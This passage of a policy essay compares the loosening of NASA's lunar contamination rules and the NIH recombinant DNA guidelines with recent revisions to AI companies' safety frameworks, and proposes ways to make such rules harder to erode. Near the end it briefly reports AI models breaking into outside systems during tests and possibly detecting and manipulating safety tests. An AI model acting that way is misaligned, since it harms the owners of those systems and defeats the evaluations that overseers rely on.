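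COSPAR has been more flexible about methods than about goals. It accepts in its policy that astronauts working on the surface cannot keep every process in a closed system, and that guidelines for crewed missions may differ from those for robots. In September 2026 its panel endorsed letting Mars missions use a risk calculation instead of the existing detailed rules. This could reduce the work for a mission without changing the goal, or it could weaken protection if the calculation relies on optimistic assumptions. COSPAR's decision to keep a sentence about goals is useful evidence of restraint, but its judgment of an actual crewed mission will be stronger evidence.

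### The recombinant DNA guidelines

The US controls on recombinant DNA were also anticipatory. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different sources, and in the early 1970s some of them worried that the technique might accidentally produce a dangerous organism, though nobody had seen this happen. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and recommended containment levels based on each experiment's suspected risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

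The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA bound scientists through their funding, much as NASA's contracts bind companies. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress (Johnson, 1982), reports that most firms complied voluntarily. Several bills would have extended the controls to private research, but none passed. NIH then loosened the guidelines step by step.

| Date | What NIH changed |
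|---|---|
| December 1978 | Eased containment for work with *E. coli* K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of bacteria, and created a public procedure for revisions |
| January 1980 | Lowered containment for some K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify only a local safety committee |
| November 1980 | Lowered containment for more types of host cell and changed the notification rules again |
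| July 1981 | Exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Revised the guidelines again but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

Laboratory experience drove much of this. About 80% of the experiments used K-12, so researchers could learn a great deal about one organism. The National Library of Medicine's introduction to *Excerpt from Donald S. Fredrickson's diary*, by the then director of NIH, attributes the first easing to a growing realisation that adding foreign DNA to K-12 did not create the environmental hazards scientists had feared. Johnson likewise reported that many people had come to see the early risk estimates as exaggerated.

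An industry was forming at the same time. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, described drug companies' curiosity about the technique and invitations for molecular biologists to brief Wall Street. In June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms. NIH had already relaxed the guidelines twice by then, so the ruling cannot have caused the first changes, although commercial hopes predated it.

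Researchers also had an interest in lighter rules, because containment slowed their work. The 1981 exemption followed a letter from representatives of the local safety committees, which belonged to the institutions that did the research. In *Molecular Politics*, a history of the controls in the United States and Britain, Susan Wright puts "new evidence" in quotation marks in her chapter on the politics of risk assessment. She argues that treating the dispute as technical suited leading researchers and industry. The timing gives her some support, since NIH proposed its plan for a risk assessment programme in April 1979, four months after it first relaxed the guidelines.

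But the regulated scientists did not get everything they asked for. In April 1981 two biologists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's advisory committee referred the idea to a working group, which opposed voluntary rules. In February 1982 the committee voted 17 to 3 for an alternative that kept the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding and required advance review of certain experiments.

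The DNA case makes it harder to treat the growth of an industry as proof of erosion. The rules loosened while commercial interest grew, but there was also evidence that a common type of experiment was safer than people had feared. People outside NIH could challenge that evidence, because the agency had to publish a proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met, and the committee then discussed the proposal and any comments in public.

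NASA's lunar directive compares badly on both points. NIH moved from high containment to exemption over several years, mainly for organisms that researchers had studied. NASA removed every duty for about 99% of the Moon's surface at once, and invited comments after the directive was in force. It also had no equivalent experience. Researchers who handle a bacterium for years have some chance of noticing that it causes illness, but a lander can contaminate polar ice without anyone noticing until an instrument analyses the ice. The absence of reported harm on the Moon by 2020 was therefore very weak evidence of safety.

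### Whether the old rule mattered enough to defend

A third explanation is that NASA dropped the lunar rule because it imposed little burden and achieved little. The agency had prepared the required documents for years, and the National Academies reprinted the organic inventory for GRAIL, a NASA lunar orbiter mission, as an example of routine practice. Lunar inventories were hard to use, so few people outside the planetary protection office had an immediate reason to defend them.

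This explains why the rule changed so easily in both directions. An official who wanted to simplify lunar missions could stop requiring the reports without endangering anyone or visibly stopping any research. Requiring most of them again the next year was also fairly easy, because complying took little effort.

The rule had cost little and produced poorly organised records for years, and NASA had left it in place, so neither fact explains why the agency acted in 2020. Plans for crewed and commercial landings made officials look at the rule again.

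NASA also partly controlled how useful the inventories were. If the agency files them badly, scientists will not use them, and that lack of use then becomes an argument for abolishing them. This explanation will also weaken if NASA flies 30 robotic landers to the south pole, because the paperwork will cost more and the records will describe far more contamination.

### What the evidence favours

There is strong evidence that NASA decided to reopen the lunar rules more because of new plans for the Moon than because of new findings about it. The board gave easier exploration as a reason for its recommendation, cited no lunar research to support it, and worked while NASA was preparing to buy many more landings. Some scientists also wanted reform, but they were mainly concerned with Mars, sample return and how NASA made its rules.

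The evidence fairly strongly suggests that the removal of exhaust reporting in July 2020 was erosion. Lunar scientists had raised the concern, NASA admitted that it did not understand how contaminants travelled, and it acted before the review that could have helped. The agency's own timetable is a more likely cause than direct pressure from companies. They had a motive, but there is little proof that they influenced this clause. Drafts and correspondence from the nine months between the board's report and the directive could change that judgement.

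The loss of the organic inventory at the poles looks more like a hurried mistake than a concession to industry, though this is only moderately likely. The lighter duties COSPAR adopted for ordinary landers in 2021 mostly correct a rule that was too broad. The evidence for this is good, because the panel still required reports on the contaminants most likely to reach the ice and a full inventory where solid materials matter most.

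Isaacman's review could provide another test. In January 2026 Benardini and colleagues opened a briefing to COSPAR's panel with the executive order's goals, and told the panel that "Moon-to-Mars is our #1 priority!" Two months later their office questioned the value of lunar reporting but also planned to extend its requirements to crewed missions, which would add duties. If NASA drops exhaust reports without new evidence that exhaust is harmless to polar research, erosion will again be the better explanation. If it keeps those reports and shortens only the lists that scientists cannot use, the change will look much more like correction.

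## What the lunar case predicts for precautionary AI standards

Like the rules for Moon landings, precautionary AI standards are anticipatory, applying to developers before any AI catastrophe has happened. NASA reopened the lunar rules more because of its new plans for the Moon than because of new findings about it, and AI developers' plans are worth far more money than any lunar lander. If those plans affect AI standards in the same way, the frameworks and laws that companies and governments revised in 2025 and 2026 should show signs of it.

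### What these standards require

Many AI standards rest on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer must have certain safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, so it needs safeguards during development too. An internal group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

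Anthropic has had a similar framework since September 2023. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for models that could sabotage the work they are trusted with, automate AI research, or help people make chemical or biological weapons.

Some duties come from law, so a company cannot rewrite them as it can its voluntary framework. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

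Nobody seems to have published a comparison of precautionary AI standards with planetary protection. Writers on AI governance more often compare AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) draws on a literature that includes proposed lessons from the International Atomic Energy Agency and from arms control. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies to AI the precautionary principle, the idea in international law that states should act against serious threats without waiting for scientific certainty. *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* treats planetary protection as risk regulation, alongside space debris and space weather.

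### Five predictions

The table derives five predictions from the lunar case and gives a result that would count against each.

| Prediction for AI standards | What happened in planetary protection | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope narrows before anyone repeals the rule | In 2020 NASA kept a documentation category but applied it to about 1% of the Moon's surface and to historic sites | Someone repeals a rule whose scope is still intact |
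| Limits give way to documentation | NASA's 1960 procedures included sterilising lunar spacecraft; from 2008 the rules asked only for documents | Standards keep or add conditions that can stop a release |
| A leading actor moves before the consensus body | NASA acted eleven months before COSPAR | Developers wait for a common standard before changing their own |
| People question reporting as activity speeds up | In 2026 NASA's planetary protection office doubted the value of lunar reports | Reports become more frequent and detailed as releases speed up |
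| Rules last longest where few have money at stake | COSPAR relaxed its lunar rules but extended strict defaults to more icy worlds | The strictest rules survive in the most profitable activities |

The prediction about documentation has the weakest basis. NASA dropped sterilisation in 1963, and lunar missions had no planetary protection requirements for years after Apollo, so COSPAR's 2008 documentation rule made the rules stricter.

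Anyone making these predictions in December 2026 already knows much of the record, so a match is weaker evidence than it would be for a prediction made in 2021. Most of the detailed evidence also comes from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Narrower scope

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The standard applied to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to defend against. The earlier exclusion had covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's online history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

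Anthropic gave a technical reason for easing its standard. It thought that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by using a stolen one, and that few employees could steal the weights. COSPAR made a similar argument in 2021, when it stopped asking for a list of the solid materials on landers bound for sites far from the poles. But Anthropic was judging the risk from its own staff, and it benefited from the easier standard.

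OpenAI narrowed its framework a month earlier by removing persuasion. It said it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that this made mandatory testing for disinformation risks voluntary. OpenAI had itself chosen five criteria for the risks it would track. One was that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which gradual damage to public debate fits badly.

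An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not remove them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). These duties are an imperfect test of what the lunar case predicts, because many of them concern uses such as hiring and credit, where the possible harms are familiar.

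Other changes widened the standards. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. Its 2026 policy requires public reports on some models it uses only internally. The EU's amendment also added a ban on AI "nudification" apps.

The prediction holds for the three examples of narrowing, but narrowing alone is not evidence of erosion. A regulator correcting a rule that was too broad would also narrow it rather than repeal it.

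### From limits to documents

The closest match to the lunar pattern is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original version as saying that the company would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. An earlier text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if the company had put the required safeguards in place and carried out a follow-up assessment.

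The rewrite dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The rewrite also added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The reports, published every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's models and explain whether the benefits justify it. The roadmap lists goals that are "not hard commitments".

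Anthropic kept some of its limits. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

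Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic did not argue that AI had become less dangerous. Two weeks before the rewrite, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

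That argument can be right even if the risk is growing, unlike the argument that a lunar landing is harmless. But Anthropic gave up a commitment because of a forecast about its rivals, and it wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that some old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work, and accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause regardless of what others did. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders nonetheless thought the company had broken its commitments. In another post, thezvi called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

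OpenAI's framework is evidence against the prediction, because it kept conditions that can stop a release and added reports on safeguards. How much these conditions bind the company is disputed. A critical review from 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argued that the framework was vague about how confident OpenAI had to be, and that the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model. OpenAI was therefore still applying its threshold, including before release.

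### Who moves first

AI has no body with COSPAR's standing, so a developer can change its safety framework without waiting for international consensus. Anthropic and OpenAI each rewrote theirs on their own schedule. They also wrote down how a rival's behaviour could affect their safeguards.

OpenAI's 2025 clause applies if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements in response, but it must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective, presumably compared with the other developer's.

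These conditions are stricter than those NASA set itself in 2020, when it relaxed its lunar rules before asking the National Academies to examine the science. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them. Small adjustments could also add up. If ten of them each raised the yearly chance of severe harm by 0.05 percentage points, OpenAI might reasonably consider each too small to matter, but together they would raise it by half a percentage point.

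Anthropic's clauses can raise its safeguards as well as lower them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained, it must match or exceed their protection and delay its own work until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its work.

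Leading companies have also moved first towards stricter practice. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later called for similar steps across the industry.

The prediction therefore holds for timing but does not cover whether the leader will relax or tighten its standards. AI differs more from the lunar case in what happens afterwards. NASA returned to COSPAR's categories after fourteen months because they were a common standard that its partners used. The nearest equivalents for AI are laws, which do not cover everything in the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that some of the company's voluntary practices go beyond current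 legal requirements. If OpenAI dropped one of those practices, it would have no agreed standard to return to.

### Reporting as development speeds up

Developers have made some safety reporting slower or less widely available as development has accelerated. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its main evaluations from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. It said that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In July 2026 it stopped promising every employee with regular clearance a fully unredacted Risk Report. At least 200 employees must still receive one, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions.

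OpenAI chose to automate more of its tests to keep up with frequent releases. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted in 2025 that the new framework followed reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews.

A fixed reporting interval also covers more progress when development is faster. The information in an Anthropic Risk Report can be 30 days old at publication and about seven months old by the next report, which may come six months later. If AI were improving twice as fast as before, those seven months would contain as much progress as fourteen did previously. Anthropic reduces this problem by promising extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

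Anthropic has already had trouble recognising acceleration in time. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's planned stock market listing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. In November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

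That threshold requires progress at double the earlier rate, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. In its public report, Anthropic said only that the factor was less than 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

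The review is also evidence against the lunar prediction. When the pace increased, NASA's planetary protection office questioned the value of reports. Anthropic added reports, gave METR confidential data, and required itself to disclose every redaction in the public version. But it withheld forecasts about future models, so readers cannot fully check a determination based on expectations.

### Where money is at stake

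Almost every rule for advanced AI affects somebody's revenue, but some cost much more than others. A filter that blocks help with making biological weapons turns away few paying customers, although it can inconvenience biologists. Stopping work on the next model delays the product a developer's income depends on. In 2026 Anthropic kept its biological safeguards and gave up its pause commitment. It also moved a very demanding level of security, meant to withstand well-resourced attackers, into its recommendations for the industry.

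The EU's amendment shows the same contrast. It postponed duties that affect many businesses but added a ban on apps that few respectable companies would defend.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of money. Anthropic already had working biological safeguards, so promising them was easier than promising the security its future models might need. The harm from nudification apps was already visible. Comparing COSPAR's rules for the Moon with its rules for Europa doesn't isolate the effect of money either.

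Some evidence counts against this prediction. OpenAI announced that its upcoming model might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold, even though programming and cybersecurity are valuable markets. Anthropic told potential investors in a prospectus that it had met its threshold for automated research, which could bring expensive duties. Companies have strong legal reasons to disclose risks in a prospectus, so this is weaker evidence of restraint than a voluntary announcement would be. The prediction fits the rules Anthropic and the EU wrote better than it fits what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed.

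### Evidence against a general weakening

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from developing and running models to safety projects. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

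NASA did nothing on the Moon comparable to the six-week pause in pretraining. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it. Its effect on the risk may be small. In December 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

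Anthropic's delay appears to have been voluntary. The firmest promise to delay in its policy depends on the company having a clear lead, and Amodei described a close race. The company had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It therefore did more than its written rule required, and its leaders could just as freely go back to doing only what the rule requires.

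Amodei also proposed binding law. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to RBC's Russian report *Глава Anthropic Дарио Амодеи назвал пять принципов для «ограничения скорости» самосовершенствования ИИ* (2026), one of the limits is a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a new frontier model.

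We would not expect this from a company that only wanted lighter rules. It also fits the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment, since a law would slow its competitors too. But a leading company can gain from rules that smaller rivals find expensive. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The details of a bill, such as whether it exempts small developers and who appoints the evaluators, would help us tell these explanations apart.

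The White House accord of September 2026 extended outside checks to more companies. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. This is more scrutiny than any private Moon lander faces after launch. But the accord is voluntary, as of 5 December the deadline had not passed, and an auditor checks compliance with a standard but does not necessarily limit what a company may build.

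Public opinion also favours caution. An October 2026 AP-NORC poll report, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64% of American adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. Lunar inventories never had such public support. Polls cannot show how many people would change their vote over a safety framework, but they make it riskier for a politician to be seen weakening one.

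### Where the analogy breaks down

An AI catastrophe would mainly harm people, whereas lunar contamination mostly harms research. Scientists who lose evidence from polar ice may not have been born when the lander that contaminated it touched down. Unlike NASA's officials, the people who write AI standards, invest in AI companies and vote would be exposed to the harm themselves, so they have a personal reason to keep protections. That reason is weaker for someone who thinks a catastrophe is remote or expects a rival to cause one anyway.

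The scale of the harm differs just as much. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes threats to human existence, and no plausible contamination of the Moon comes close to that. A probability of error that NASA could accept for a lunar inventory might be far too high for an AI model, so a relaxation that looks modest could matter more. The potential benefits of AI are also much larger than those of simpler paperwork for lunar missions, which gives supporters of relaxation a stronger argument than NASA had.

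Developers wrote the main AI frameworks from the beginning, whereas planetary protection started with scientists and companies gained influence over it decades later. The closest parallel to Anthropic or OpenAI is therefore NASA, which wrote its own requirements while planning its own missions. A developer can revise its rules faster than NASA did. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of these made the company more accountable. The April changes, for example, let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

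AI incidents have occurred, so AI standards are no longer based only on anticipated harms. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. Regulators can learn from incidents like these before a catastrophe, as biologists did with recombinant DNA but nobody could with the lunar ice.

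However, AI models could distort the evidence about their own safety, which lunar ice cannot do. Anthropic's policy warns that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. If so, a long record without incidents could mean either that the models are safe or that they are better at hiding what they do.

These differences make the lunar case more useful for identifying weak points in AI rules than for forecasting how strict the rules will be. Public fear of AI and visible incidents could easily outweigh the kinds of pressures that loosened reporting rules for lunar missions.

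### Rules that are harder to erode

#### Say what evidence would change the rule

NASA could have written in 2020 that exhaust reports would end once instruments at the lunar poles detected no trace of landings. An AI developer could similarly commit to keeping a biological safeguard until controlled trials showed that people with an unrestricted model did no better than people without one. The rule should also list findings that would make it stricter. That would make it easier to tell whether a later change to the rule was a correction or a concession to interests.

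The objection is that nobody knows years ahead which evidence will matter. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too strict. It has since revised its threshold for automated research several times, most recently in July 2026, and admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A developer could reduce this problem by specifying the question it will use new evidence to answer, while allowing the test to change.

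#### Publish a relaxation before it takes effect

NASA invited comments on its lunar directive only after it took effect, whereas the National Institutes of Health gave 30 days' notice before its committee discussed changes to the recombinant DNA guidelines. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may get no notice. Giving 30 days' notice before relaxing a rule would let outsiders find mistakes such as NASA's biological inventory for the lunar poles. Companies could still tighten rules immediately.

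Critics could answer that a month is a long time in AI. In that time, a faulty requirement might block a useful model or waste safety staff's time, as the defender of Anthropic's rewrite complained the old rules did. People would also argue over which changes count as relaxations, since a single revision often loosens one duty and tightens another.

#### Put an expiry date on changes made because of a rival

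NASA's interim directive was due to lapse after a year unless the agency extended it. OpenAI's clause on competitors, as announced in 2025, has no such time limit. If OpenAI lowers a requirement because a rival has released a dangerous system, the original requirement could return automatically after six months unless OpenAI shows that the rival's system is still a threat.

A company might renew the exception every time without much thought. Expiry dates also make planning harder, as NASA's changes to the lunar rules could for missions in development. A developer that designed a product around the lower requirement would have a strong reason to ask for another extension.

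#### Keep the records even when a limit goes

An AI developer, like a lunar operator before launch, has information that outsiders may not be able to reconstruct later, such as how it trained a model, what tests the model failed and which safeguards were running. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development once it reaches its threshold for automated research. Other developers could keep such records for a fixed number of years, even if they no longer had to meet a particular limit.

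Full logs would be valuable to thieves and competitors. Anthropic withheld some of the material METR had seen, saying it could help other developers move faster. An independent archive with restricted access could protect trade secrets, but it would also put many companies' secrets in one place.

#### Give the judgement to someone who does not sell the product

COSPAR's panel had no company members, and in 2021 it kept requiring exhaust reports after NASA had dropped them. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. METR's review shows that outsiders with access can disagree with a developer in public.

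Most of the expertise and nearly all of the data are inside the AI companies, so an outside body would need access that developers can currently refuse and staff whom the same developers are trying to hire. It could also be too slow. COSPAR took about eighteen months to revise its lunar categories, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time.
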